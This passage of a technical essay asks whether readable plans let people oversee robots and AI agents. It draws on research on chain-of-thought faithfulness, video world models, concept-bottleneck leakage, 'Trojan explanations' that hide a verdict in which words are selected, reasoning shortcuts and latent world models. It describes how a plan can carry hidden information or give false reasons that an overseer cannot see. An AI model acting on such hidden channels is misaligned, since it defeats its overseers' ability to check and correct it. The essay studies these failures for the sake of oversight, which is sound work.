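- a misleading version of the question with the original reasoning and answer;
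- the reasoning and answer with no question at all.

Then, while the model computes its answer, they set all direct attention from the answer to the question to zero in every layer. They report an average relative improvement of 37% in faithfulness over the strongest earlier methods, with competitive accuracy.

The answer depends on more than the words of the text, so this is not a planning bottleneck. The transformer's cache still holds the vectors it computed for each word while the question was visible. Suppose the warehouse robot writes "drive to aisle C" twice, once after an image of an empty aisle and once after an image with a second box in it. The words are identical, but the stored vectors can differ, and so can the action. Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and count such information as passing through the reasoning, but an overseer who reads only the words can't see it.

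They also report that masking gave better accuracy and faithfulness than deleting the question. The better accuracy would make sense if the vectors carry useful information about the question that the words leave out. An engineer can check for this by giving the model the same words in a new context and seeing whether the answer changes.

### From answers to motor commands

These results all concern answers to questions, so they apply to action only by analogy, with the camera image as the question and the motor command as the answer. The analogy is weakest where the amount of information matters. A short paragraph can contain an entire mathematics problem, but it can't give the position of everything in a camera image to the nearest centimetre. An executor that received only "lift the can by its rim" couldn't determine where to put the gripper.

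A generated video can supply that geometry. UniPi (Du et al., 2023) is an early system of this kind. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) places it among the methods that imagine first and execute afterwards. A video generator takes the current image and an instruction and produces frames of the task being done. In UniPi, an *inverse dynamics model* then infers the motor commands that lead from each frame to the next. If the gripper is open in one frame and half closed in the next, the model should output a command to close the gripper.

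This division lets the generator learn from ordinary video, which is plentiful. Only the inverse dynamics model needs recordings that include motor commands.

### What else reaches the decoder

In the general form that Zhang and colleagues give for these systems, the action decoder receives the predicted frames and the current observation:

$$p\big(a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1} \,\big|\, \hat o_{t+1},\dots,\hat o_{t+H},\ o_t\big)$$

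The hats mark predicted frames. The decoder also receives the current observation $o_t$, which may let it choose actions without using the video. For example, if a robot at a table with a cup picks up the cup in nearly all the training recordings, the decoder can learn to predict the action from the current image and largely ignore the predicted frames. If the generator then produces a video of the arm reaching for a plate, the robot may still pick up the cup.

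Other designs are further from a bottleneck. Some don't finish generating the video and instead give the decoder the generator's internal features, which people can't watch. Others use one network to produce the video and the actions together, so the video shows a plan but the actions don't have to pass through it. Still others use video prediction only as a training task and can drop it afterwards.

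CueNav, the system in *Visual Cue Guided Video Planning for Generalizable Robot Navigation* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes much closer to a bottleneck. It steers wheeled and legged robots by generating the next 16 video frames, at ten frames per second, from 21 recent camera frames and an instruction. A separate program then computes the *optical flow* between successive frames, which records how far and in what direction each point in the image has moved. The decoder, an inverse dynamics model, receives only these flow fields and turns them into speeds and turning rates. A sign in the image can influence the robot through the generator, but the decoder can't read it, because flow doesn't record colours or letters as such.

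A little information still reaches the decoder without passing through the plan. The decoder receives 17 flow fields for every 15 actions. Fifteen are between predicted frames, one is between the latest real frame and the first predicted one, and one is between two real frames. This last field shows how the robot has just been moving, which helps the decoder allow for motor delays. It also contains a rough picture of the surroundings, since nearby objects shift more than distant ones as the robot drives past.

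Song and colleagues found that a car's speed, recent positions and route were enough to determine most of its driving, so a record of recent motion may not be harmless. An engineer could test whether it matters here by keeping the 16 fields that involve predicted frames and replacing the remaining one with a field from another trip.

The choice of decoder also affects whether the robot does what the video shows. Lee and colleagues replaced the inverse dynamics model with a program that reconstructs the camera's path from the generated video and a simple controller that follows it. With the same video generator, the success rate at driving to a named object fell from 93% to 67%, with 30 trials per decoder. The real camera images also differed visibly from the generated ones. Anyone who approves a video is therefore relying on a particular decoder, and in CueNav that decoder is specific to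 one camera position. If someone knocks the camera out of place, the same flow may require a different command, and the video doesn't show this.

### Small faults in the picture, large faults in the motion

*Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how a decoder treats a video differently from a human viewer. Its generator produces 49-frame clips, about three seconds of motion for a two-armed robot. An inverse dynamics model takes a few neighbouring frames at a time and outputs joint positions. It reduces each visual feature it has learned to one pair of image coordinates, and nobody has chosen what those features are.

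Generated videos sometimes show a robot arm bending where it has no joint or jumping between frames. The decoder turned these artefacts into jerky commands, especially for the last joint and the gripper. Wang, Liu and colleagues add that decoded commands can exceed the robot's limits even when the video has no visible fault.

For example, suppose an artefact shifts a joint by 0.1 radians (less than six degrees) for one frame. At 16 frames per second, the decoded speed is $0.1 \times 16 = 1.6$ radians per second in one direction and then the same in the other, so the acceleration is $3.2 \times 16 = 51.2$ radians per second squared. A viewer could easily miss a flicker that lasts a sixteenth of a second, but the motor receives a command to reverse abruptly.

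The proposed remedy, EVA, uses the decoder to train the generator while keeping the decoder fixed. It decodes each generated video into commands, computes their speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and rewards videos whose commands are smooth and within the robot's limits. People rated videos generated before and after this training from 210 starting images and instructions, without knowing which system had made them. In separate trials, the robot executed the decoded commands on the same 21 simulated tasks.

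| | Before EVA (%) | After EVA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The arm looks intact and moves continuously | 70.5 | 91.4 |
| Contact with objects looks plausible | 83.3 | 86.2 |
| The video follows the instruction | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| All of these, and the video shows the task completed | 68.1 | 83.8 |
| The robot completed the task | 45.8 | 52.3 |

After training, people found no fault with 84% of the videos, but the robot completed only 52% of the tasks. The two figures don't refer to the same attempts, and one attempt can involve several videos, so the difference doesn't show how many videos misled viewers. But the share of videos that looked flawless rose by 16 points while the success rate rose by only 6.5, which suggests that more convincing videos are weak evidence of a more successful robot.

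The gain in success doesn't depend on one particular decoder. Success also rose, from 43.5% to 49.7%, with a second inverse dynamics model that had a different architecture and played no part in the training. Similarly, the improvement from Llama's texts held when other language models read them.

Even in this system, a little information bypasses the video. On LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, the decoder outputs target positions for the hand, and a controller converts each one into a movement relative to the hand's measured position, 20 times a second. That measurement is a few numbers that the controller uses in a fixed and known way, so it weakens the bottleneck far less than a camera image would.

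### What a person can check, and how fast

Text and video plans suit different checks. A person can redo the arithmetic in a text plan, question a reason, or find a condition such as "stop if the lid is stuck". A video shows a single future and gives no reasons, but it shows which object the robot will take and whether its arm will pass over someone's hand, though not how hard the gripper will squeeze. The automatic check used by Wang, Liu and colleagues has the same limitation, because they note that their reward doesn't explicitly model force, friction or torque.

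A program can catch some problems that a person watching the video misses, because the decoder can produce the commands before the robot moves. On three tasks, generating four videos and executing the one with the best-scoring commands raised success from 53.0% to 63.3%. Smoothing the commands afterwards didn't help. But a program that checks only smoothness and limits approves an arm that does nothing. When Wang, Liu and colleagues continued training for too long, they got videos with high rewards in which the robot hardly moved or touched objects in the wrong way. A person would immediately notice an arm that doesn't move, so the two checks complement each other.

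Little is known about how long people need for such checks. Viteri and colleagues leave studies with human readers to future work, and the EVA paper gives no rating times. At four words per second, reading a 100-token text takes roughly 20 seconds, and checking its reasoning takes longer. Watching a three-second video once takes three seconds, but a viewer may have to go through it frame by frame to notice an arm that deforms in only one frame.

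With CueNav, the robot's onboard computer takes about four seconds to generate a video plan, and the robot then drives for a second and a half before it needs another. A person could watch each clip in less time than the computer takes to make it, but somebody would have to approve 40 clips for every minute of driving.

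## Information in a plan that its reader does not see

Forcing every action through a plan doesn't guarantee that the plan's words keep their ordinary meanings. The words may carry extra information that no reader would look for, or they may mean something else entirely. For example, "slowly" might come to determine which corridor an agent takes.

The best evidence for this comes from classifiers, networks that sort images or texts into categories. Researchers have built many classifiers in which a few named variables are the only route from input to answer, just as the plan is the only route to action in a planning bottleneck. These classifiers neither plan nor act, so applying the results to planners is an inference. The inference is safer when a result follows from the architecture itself than when it depends on a particular network's training.

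### Two concepts that should be useless

A concept bottleneck model classifies in two steps. Given a photograph of a bird, a concept network outputs one number for each item on a human-written list, such as "black wings" or "pointed beak". A label predictor receives only these numbers and outputs the species. A value of 0.83 for "black wings" should mean an 83% probability that the bird has black wings. A person can check the value against the photograph and overwrite it if it is wrong.

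*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues in which a concept bottleneck model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The model had just two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4", and the experimenters removed all 3s and 4s from the training and test images, so the correct value of both concepts was zero for every image. Somebody who knew only that a digit was neither a 3 nor a 4 could do no better than guess, yet the model was right about 69% of the time.

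Lockhart and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler label predictor, which compares each image's concept values with those of the three most similar training examples. Its accuracy was 67.3%, but fell to 50.5% when they first rounded each concept value to 0 or 1.

The concept network outputs a value near zero for every image, but the exact value depends on the digit's shape and so carries information about the digit. Suppose the network typically outputs 0.002 for a 7 and 0.0005 for an 8. A person reads both as "not a 3", but the label predictor can learn that the larger value usually goes with an odd digit.

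Leaving the 3s and 4s in the data tests this explanation. The concepts then determine the parity of about a fifth of the digits, and guessing gets half of the others right, so a model that uses only the concepts should reach 60% accuracy. Lockhart and colleagues measured 59.6% with rounded values and 64.2% with unrounded values.

Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the task as

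$$I(\hat C;Y) > I(C;Y)$$

Here $C$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat C$ is the value the model computes for it, and $Y$ is the correct answer to the task. In words, the computed value carries more information about the answer than the true value would. In the digit experiment the right side is zero, because a concept that is always false carries no information about the answer. To be right 67.3% of the time when two answers are equally likely, a model needs at least $1 - H(0.327) \approx 0.09$ bits of information about the answer, where $H(0.327)$ is the entropy of an event that happens 32.7% of the time. A leak of about a tenth of a bit can therefore raise accuracy by 17 percentage points.

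### Why standard training permits leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute leakage to the training objective. Standard training rewards a model for correct labels and for variables that predict the concepts. Each variable must therefore encode its concept, but nothing penalises it for encoding more. In the worst case, a single variable could encode the entire image and still satisfy the requirement. The label predictor does receive only the concept variables, so the paper's title refers to the lack of a limit on what those variables contain.

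To remedy this, they penalise $I(Z_j;X \mid C_j)$, the information that the variable $Z_j$ gives about the image $X$ once the true concept $C_j$ is known. For a yes-or-no concept, training pulls the variable towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and random noise blurs the small differences that remain. Images of a 7 and an 8 would then get nearly the same value for "this is a 3". The method needs training data labelled with the correct value of every concept, which designers of planners will rarely have for each part of a plan.

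A model's accuracy doesn't show whether it leaks. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models trained on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. Both had an accuracy of 1.000 on concepts and labels. The team then replaced the computed concept values with the true ones, which should make no difference if a model already has every concept right. One model lost no accuracy, but the other scored 67.4 percentage points below a label predictor trained on the true concepts. Training had put a tenth as much weight on the concepts in this leaky model as in the other. Its label predictor presumably relied on the decimals in the computed values, which disappear when the values are exactly 0 and 1.

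They also measure the leak directly, as the excess information about the label, divided by the label's entropy:

$$\mathrm{CTL} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c, y) - I(c, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

The average of this score over all concepts correlated with the loss of accuracy in the replacement test, with coefficients ranging from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets. A high score is therefore a useful but imperfect warning.

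Researchers disagree about whether rounding stops leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues treat their models with yes-or-no concepts as free of leakage by definition. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites Mahinpei and colleagues as evidence that such models leak too, though less. The two claims probably concern models trained in different ways. A rounded value can still be wrong in an informative way. If a concept network outputs "black wings" for every crow, including a rare white one, the value carries information about the species as well as the colour. A label predictor trained on these outputs can use that information. In the models that Parisini and colleagues call hard, the label predictor is trained on the true concepts, so its training data contains no such errors.

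### When the list of concepts is too short

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is often necessary, because the list of concepts is nearly always incomplete. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. To avoid this, somebody would have to think of every relevant concept in advance and label it in every training example.

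The paper's main test uses bird photographs and only 22 concepts. A strict model, whose label predictor learned from the true concepts, identified 47.6% of the species correctly. A leaky model, whose label predictor also received 500 unlabelled values computed from the image, identified 73.3%. The two models' concept values were about equally good at separating images that have a concept from images that don't, scoring 93.9 and 93.7 out of 100.

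The paper defends only what it calls *benign* leakage. The extra information must make up for what the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in the part of the representation that a person changes when correcting that concept. Several leaky models don't meet these conditions and hardly react to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore added a training goal that rewards the right answer when all concepts have their true values, and the same kinds of model then responded well to corrections.

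A comparison of weights gave a similar result. The strict model and the leaky one shared, on average, 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. Two training runs of the strict model shared 4.45, and without the added goal the leaky model shared only 2.01 with the strict one. By the usual measures, then, the leaky model is about as interpretable as the strict one and much more accurate.

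For an overseer, this defence isn't enough. The five largest weights are a small part of a label predictor with 522 inputs. The unlabelled values probably changed the result for about a quarter of the images, and a person who reads only the 22 concepts can't see those values. In a planning bottleneck, they would be a side path around the readable plan. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users can't fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning, but replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts. That seems mistaken for the strictest models, whose label predictor receives only the 22 yes-or-no values, because those values completely explain its output. Such a model makes more mistakes, but a reader can see which concept values led to each one.

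A birdwatcher would reasonably prefer the more accurate model, but someone who has to approve a robot's next move has more reason to prefer the strict one. The paper also sets aside the worry that leaked information may include accidental correlations that fail in new surroundings, calling it legitimate but not specific to concept models. This worry matters a great deal for oversight, because a reader most needs the plan to be complete in unusual situations.

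A planner's vocabulary can also be too small, like the few driving commands that Wagner and colleagues used. If a designer lets the executor get the missing detail from another source, the car may drive better, but the overseer approves an incomplete plan. Adding commands avoids this, but only if someone knows which ones are missing.

### Selected words that encode the verdict

Some text classifiers have a bottleneck made of ordinary words. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-stage classifier of this kind, called FRESH.

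1. A support network learns the task from complete texts. Its only use is to give each word an importance score.
2. An extractor keeps the words with the highest scores, for instance a fifth of the text, and discards the others.
3. A classifier learns the task from these extracts alone and gives the verdict, such as whether a film review is positive.

Jain and colleagues call the extract an explanation that is *faithful by construction*, because the classifier had no other text to use. This holds even if the importance scores are poor. A planning bottleneck gives the same guarantee, with a plan in place of the extract.

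Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object that the guarantee doesn't ensure that readers understand the extract correctly. A selector could work out the verdict itself and encode it in its choice of words, for example by taking words from the beginning of a positive review and the end of a negative one. The classifier could then decode the verdict from the positions and ignore what the words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a *Trojan explanation*. The selector could also encode the verdict in commas, capital letters or the length of the extract.

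To test whether such a code was possible, they trained another network to guess a model's decision using only the positions of the selected words. Where the table gives two values for joint training, each value is for a different method.

| Dataset | Random guess (% correct) | Selector and classifier trained together (% correct) | FRESH, trained separately (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, single sentences) | 50.0 | 59.7 and 62.8 | 52.2 |
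| AGNews (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 and 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |
| 20News (discussion topics) | 5.0 | 9.5 | 11.1 |

Nearly all the guesses were better than chance, so the positions usually carried some information about the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg say this doesn't prove that the classifiers used it. There are also innocent explanations. Reviewers may tend to put their verdict in the same place, and a model that gives one answer more often than the others is easier to guess.

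A selector can also mislead readers with ordinary words. In an invented example, a film review contains the words "Iran" and "disappointed". The selector chooses a negative verdict because "Iran" was correlated with negative reviews in its training data, but it passes only "disappointed" to the classifier. The classifier does base its verdict on that word, and a reader would find it convincing. Yet replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the review would reverse the verdict. A planner could likewise choose a route for one reason and give a different reason in its plan.

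Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the classifier first decides from the complete text and the selector then looks for words that lead the same classifier to the same decision. Readers can correctly treat those words as supporting evidence, but the classifier no longer decides from them alone. An agent designed this way would lose the planning bottleneck, because its actions would no longer have to go through the plan.

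### Red lights and pedestrians

A variable can contain exactly the right amount of information and still have the wrong name. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain this with a self-driving car. A neural network receives the camera image and outputs two yes-or-no concepts, "red light" and "pedestrian". Under a fixed rule, the car stops if either is true and otherwise drives. The designers train the network only on whether the action is right.

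Suppose the network has swapped the two concepts, so it outputs "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights. Somebody later installs it in an ambulance and adds a rule that, in emergencies, it should pass red lights but stop for pedestrians.

| On the road | Ordinary rule, correct concepts | Ordinary rule, swapped concepts | Emergency rule, correct concepts | Emergency rule, swapped concepts |
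|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Drive | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| Red light only | Stop | Stop | Drive | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Stop | Drive |
| Both | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The swap makes no difference in any situation under the ordinary rule, but under the emergency rule it makes the ambulance drive towards the pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues call such a solution a *reasoning shortcut*, meaning that the network's actions are right and follow the rule but its concepts are wrong.

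Measures of leakage can miss this. If red lights and pedestrians are equally common, the swapped "red light" carries exactly as much information about the action as the true one. Rounding doesn't help either, because the values are already yes or no.

The network has to output "neither" on an empty road, but in each of the other three situations, any of three outputs leads to a stop. So $3^3 = 27$ ways of assigning outputs to situations always produce the right action, but only one of them is correct.

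### When more data can't help

Marconato and colleagues state that examples of correct actions can't determine the concepts whenever the rule gives the same action for different concept values and the network is flexible enough to learn any assignment. This remains true even with unlimited data that covers every situation. This is an identifiability problem, which also arises for the latent states of world models.

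More data of the same kind helps when the only problem is that there are too few examples. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, a rule adds them, and the training data contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads every 4 as a 3 and every 5 as a 6 still gets 9. Adding the example 4 + 4 = 8 rules this out, as long as the network reads each digit separately. More examples of the ordinary rule cannot solve the problem in the car example.

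Concept labels solve the problem most directly. If somebody labels the situation where only a pedestrian is present, 9 of the 27 possibilities remain, and labels for all three ambiguous situations leave only the correct one. Real images vary, so a designer would need many labelled images of each situation, which are expensive to produce.

Another task can help if its rule treats the concepts differently. If the network also has to choose the right actions under the emergency rule, and it processes the street the same way under both rules, only 4 of the 27 possibilities remain. The network always gets "pedestrian" right, but it may still be wrong about the light whenever a pedestrian is present.

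Restrictions on the architecture can work without concept labels. A designer could give one network only the part of the image around the traffic light and another only the crossing, so that the first can't react to pedestrians or the second to the light. Only the correct assignment then produces the right action in every situation. The designer still has to know in advance where each concept appears in the image.

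A designer can check for reasoning shortcuts before training anything. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, wrote a program that searches for all assignments that satisfy a given set of rules. In one example, four outputs A, B, C and D stand for the digits 0 to 3, each used once. The rules require that A and D add up to 3, and that B and C do too. Eight assignments satisfy them. Fixing B as 1 leaves two, and fixing A as 0 as well leaves only the intended one. (The paper says that fixing B leaves four, which is the count if two outputs may share a digit.)

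In favourable cases, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible assignments. In the worst case, every ambiguous output needs its own label. Checking for shortcuts can also be slow. A single alternative assignment proves that a shortcut exists, but ruling out all alternatives is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is always fast.

Plans run by an ordinary interpreter can have the same fault. If a plan consists of the action "stop" and the reason "red light", the interpreter fixes what "stop" does, but training has tested only the action, not the reason. An overseer who has read a thousand such plans may believe that the planner can tell red lights from pedestrians and approve an emergency rule that relies on that ability. Planners based on language models start with the ordinary meanings of words, so they are probably less likely to swap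 those meanings completely than a network that learns its concepts from scratch. But training for success alone does not particularly favor the ordinary meanings where another use of the words works equally well.

### Remedies for plans

A small, fixed vocabulary removes the decimals that carried the leak in the digit experiment. If the warehouse robot can choose among only twenty speeds, far fewer of a plan's 800 bits can carry a hidden code. A text plan is also made of discrete units, but a planner could still pass hidden information by writing "go" instead of "drive". To prevent this, the vocabulary must have exactly one expression for each action.

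However, some of the discarded detail may be useful. In one of Lockhart and colleagues' artificial datasets, uncertainty about the concept is a clue to the right answer, and rounding reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%. They raised it to 95.2% by running the concept network repeatedly with random parts switched off and averaging the rounded outputs. On the parity task without 3s and 4s, the same method stayed at chance (50.2%), so it conveyed real uncertainty without revealing the parity. A planner could similarly have a few fixed expressions for how certain it is.

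Shortening a plan also reduces how much information it can hide, but a choice between two actions needs only one bit, which a single word can carry. The reader can even learn less about the decision from a shorter text. Jacovi and Goldberg compare two imaginary extracts from a long and mixed product review. One contains only the word "nice", which is easy to read, but the selector must already have made its decision before choosing that word, and the reader can't tell why. A longer extract that summarises the review gives the reader much more to dispute. Designers should therefore keep the conditions and reasons that somebody checks and remove the rest of the plan.

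Training the executor separately from the planner makes it harder for the two to develop a common code. In the experiment with word positions, FRESH revealed less about the verdict than the jointly trained models on four datasets and more on two. The models also differed in other ways, so this result only weakly supports separate training.

Leakage also depends on what the executor learns from. In the parity experiment, the concept network had finished training before the label predictor began, so its training did not reward encoding parity. Parity leaked anyway because the label predictor was trained on the concept network's outputs and learned to use the parity information in them. FRESH's classifier also learns from its extractor's output. An executor trained only on plans written by people can't learn to use hidden information in a planner's outputs this way, though it may perform worse,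 as the strict bird classifier did. A fixed interpreter or kinematic model avoids the problem because it doesn't learn.

Even a fixed executor can't reveal that a planner has swapped two concepts. Detecting the swap requires comparing the plan's words with the world, for example by checking whether there was a red light each time a plan mentioned one. These checks are most useful when a wrong reading would lead to the same action as the right one, because the action's success or failure can't distinguish the two readings.

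## What a learned world model can contain unseen

If a network swaps red lights and pedestrians, a person can compare those two named outputs with the street. An overseer who relies on a learned world model's latent state to see where a plan leads has much less to check, because that state has no named outputs.

### Models that only have to predict the score

Nothing in MuZero's training makes its hidden states resemble the game it plays. As Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe it, the model starts from a recorded position, works through the next five recorded actions, and makes three predictions at each step. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, training minimises

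$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k},\, r^k) + \ell^{v}(G_{t+k},\, v^k) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},\, p^k)\Big]$$

Here $r^k$, $v^k$ and $p^k$ are the predicted reward, value and policy after $k$ steps. $u$ is the reward the game gave, $G$ is an estimate of the total future reward, and $\pi$ is the policy the search produced. Each $\ell$ measures the error of one prediction. No term compares the hidden state with the board or the screen.

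A model is *value-equivalent* if any sequence of actions, started from the same real situation, earns the same total reward in the model as in the world. If a planner only maximizes reward, this property is all it needs from a model.

Suppose the warehouse robot earns one point for each box it delivers, whether or not the box is leaking. The model may then give leaking and dry boxes the same hidden state, and the search will still find the best route. If the operator later wants the robot to leave leaking boxes alone, they can't rely on a rule over the hidden states, because those states may not distinguish leaking boxes from dry ones.

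The states that a plan passes through are even harder to read. MuZero isn't trained to make the state it predicts three steps ahead match the state it computes from the real image at that step. A decoder that works on states from real images may therefore misread predicted ones.

A world model can represent more than it is trained to predict. In chess, it probably has to represent most of the position to predict the winner several moves ahead. An overseer can assume less about what the model represents when the reward is simpler.

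### Recovering the state up to a rotation

A JEPA model has to predict the next latent state. It could do this perfectly but uselessly by mapping every image to the same vector. LeJEPA, a training method from 2025, prevents this by pushing the latent states towards a standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that, under certain conditions, this is enough to recover the true state of the world, except for a rotation. This is an identifiability result because it concerns whether training determines the model's variables uniquely.

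Let the true state $z$ consist of $N$ numbers, such as positions and joint angles. The camera turns $z$ into an image, and the encoder turns the image into a latent state $h(z)$, also of $N$ numbers. The theorem assumes that the true numbers are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that they change from one image to the next according to

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta$$

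where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how similar successive states are. Training minimises the average of $\lVert h(z') - h(z)\rVert^2$ while keeping $h(z)$ standard Gaussian. The theorem says that this average is at least $2(1-\rho)N$, and that an encoder reaches the minimum only if

$$h(z) = Qz$$

where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. It makes no assumption about the architecture of the network.

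The proof splits each latent number into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, whose shares of the variance are $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ The correlation between successive values is then

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \;\le\; \rho$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a latent number that is linear in the true variables has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, while a purely quadratic one has only 0.81. Any nonlinear distortion of the true variables therefore makes successive states less correlated and raises the loss. Once every latent number is linear, the Gaussian condition allows the latents to differ from the true variables only by a rotation or reflection.

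A second theorem gives the converse. Within worlds of independent variables whose distribution stays the same over time and whose changes include additive noise, only Gaussian variables give this guarantee of linear recovery. A third covers imperfect training. If the loss exceeds its minimum by $\delta$ and the covariance of the latent state is off by $\varepsilon$, the average squared difference between $h(z)$ and the nearest rotated copy of $z$ is at most

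$$D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.018$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.12, which is small compared with a variance of 1 per number. With $\rho = 0.99$ and the same $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, the bound rises to about 1.8, because linear and quadratic numbers are then almost equally predictable.

The theory held up in artificial worlds that satisfy its assumptions, where a linear readout of the latent state recovered more than 99.9% of the variation in up to 2,048 true variables. Klindt and colleagues also tested Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When they trained an encoder on images of randomly sampled Gaussian joint angles, those angles linearly explained up to 95% of the variation in the latent state. When they used recordings of a trained policy moving the arm, the figure never exceeded 50%. The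 recordings break several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one matters most. But a warehouse robot's logs also come from purposeful driving, so they are unlikely to resemble random Gaussian samples.

The theorem also assumes that the number of true variables is known. If the latent state has fewer dimensions than the world has variables, the encoder appears to keep some of the true variables, or combinations of them, and drop the rest. It is not yet known which ones it keeps. This may be the most important gap for an overseer, since a warehouse surely contains more than a few hundred changing facts.

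### Why a planner doesn't need "position"

A rotation sounds harmless, and for a planner it usually is. Let $p$ be the robot's position and $q$ the position of a box, both standardised. Suppose training has found the state rotated by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{p-q}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{p+q}{\sqrt2}$$

The goal is to have the robot at 1.0 with the box at 0. The planner compares two plans by their predicted distance from the goal.

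| | Robot and box $(p, q)$ | Latent state $(u, v)$ | Squared distance to the goal, in either form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | (1.0, 0.0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 |
| Plan A, robot stops early | (0.6, 0.0) | (0.42, 0.42) | 0.16 |
| Plan B, robot pushes the box away | (0.9, −0.8) | (1.20, 0.07) | 0.65 |

Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner chooses the same plan, at the same cost, whether it works with the true variables or a rotated latent version of them, as long as the rotation leaves the cost unchanged. Distance to a goal meets this condition if the goal image goes through the same encoder, because the goal then rotates too and rotations preserve distances. On 30 pairs of start and goal in Reacher, straight-line plans in the latent space of the Gaussian-trained encoder were statistically indistinguishable from ideal ones.

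Yet neither $u$ nor $v$ represents the robot's position. Suppose an engineer guesses that $v$ does, and tries to keep the robot below 0.8 by forbidding plans in which $v$ exceeds 0.8. The rule allows Plan B, where $v = 0.07$, although the robot ends up at 0.9. It also blocks a harmless plan that puts the robot and the box both at 0.6, because $v$ is then 0.85.

Finding the correct rule, $(u+v)/\sqrt2 \le 0.8$, requires labels. If a linear function of the 384 latent numbers gives the robot's position exactly, measuring that position in 384 sufficiently varied situations would determine all the weights. This is a modest amount of work for one variable, but it only works if somebody has thought of the variable and can measure it.

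### When the robot's actions enter the model

The LeJEPA theorem is about watching the world change. A planner also has to know what its own actions do. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend the result to worlds of the form

$$z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + \xi_t$$

where $a_t$ is the action, $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the state develops by itself and how actions change it. If training reaches its optimum and two conditions hold, the encoder recovers $Qz$ and the predictor recovers the average effect of every action, under the same rotation $Q$.

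One condition is that no part of the state is much less predictable than the rest. Suppose the state and action together predict 90% of the variance in the next value of one variable and 70% in that of another. The square of the first variable can be $0.9^2 = 81\%$ predictable, so an encoder could do better by storing this redundant square instead of the second variable. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the lowest share of predicted variance to exceed the square of the highest. This requirement is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, and recovery in the experiments worsened gradually around the boundary. Warehouses are difficult in this respect because shelves hardly ever move while people move unpredictably.

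The other condition is that the recorded actions vary even when the state is the same. If every driver in the training data brakes at the crossing, the data can't show what happens to a robot that doesn't brake. Let $\sigma$ be the size of the random variation in the recorded actions. Zhang and colleagues construct a predictor whose excess error is $\delta$ on the recordings but $\delta/\sigma^2$ on freely varied actions. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the second error is a hundred times the first. This example shows how bad a model can be while passing tests on its own data, but it doesn't establish how large a typical model's error is. Their simulated planners followed the same pattern, missing their goals by less as the recorded actions became more varied.

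### Separating the variables

A rotation causes problems for anything that must handle one variable at a time. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that should slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If a single latent number mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup also shifts the knife.

No amount of data about the distribution of the latent states can undo the mixing, because a standard Gaussian looks the same after any rotation. DSReg therefore uses the images as well. Suppose the cup's position affects pixels 1 and 2, and the knife's position affects pixels 3 and 4. The two unmixed variables have four connections to pixels. After a 45-degree rotation, each variable affects all four pixels, which makes eight connections. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest connections. It needs no labels and can start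 from an already trained model.

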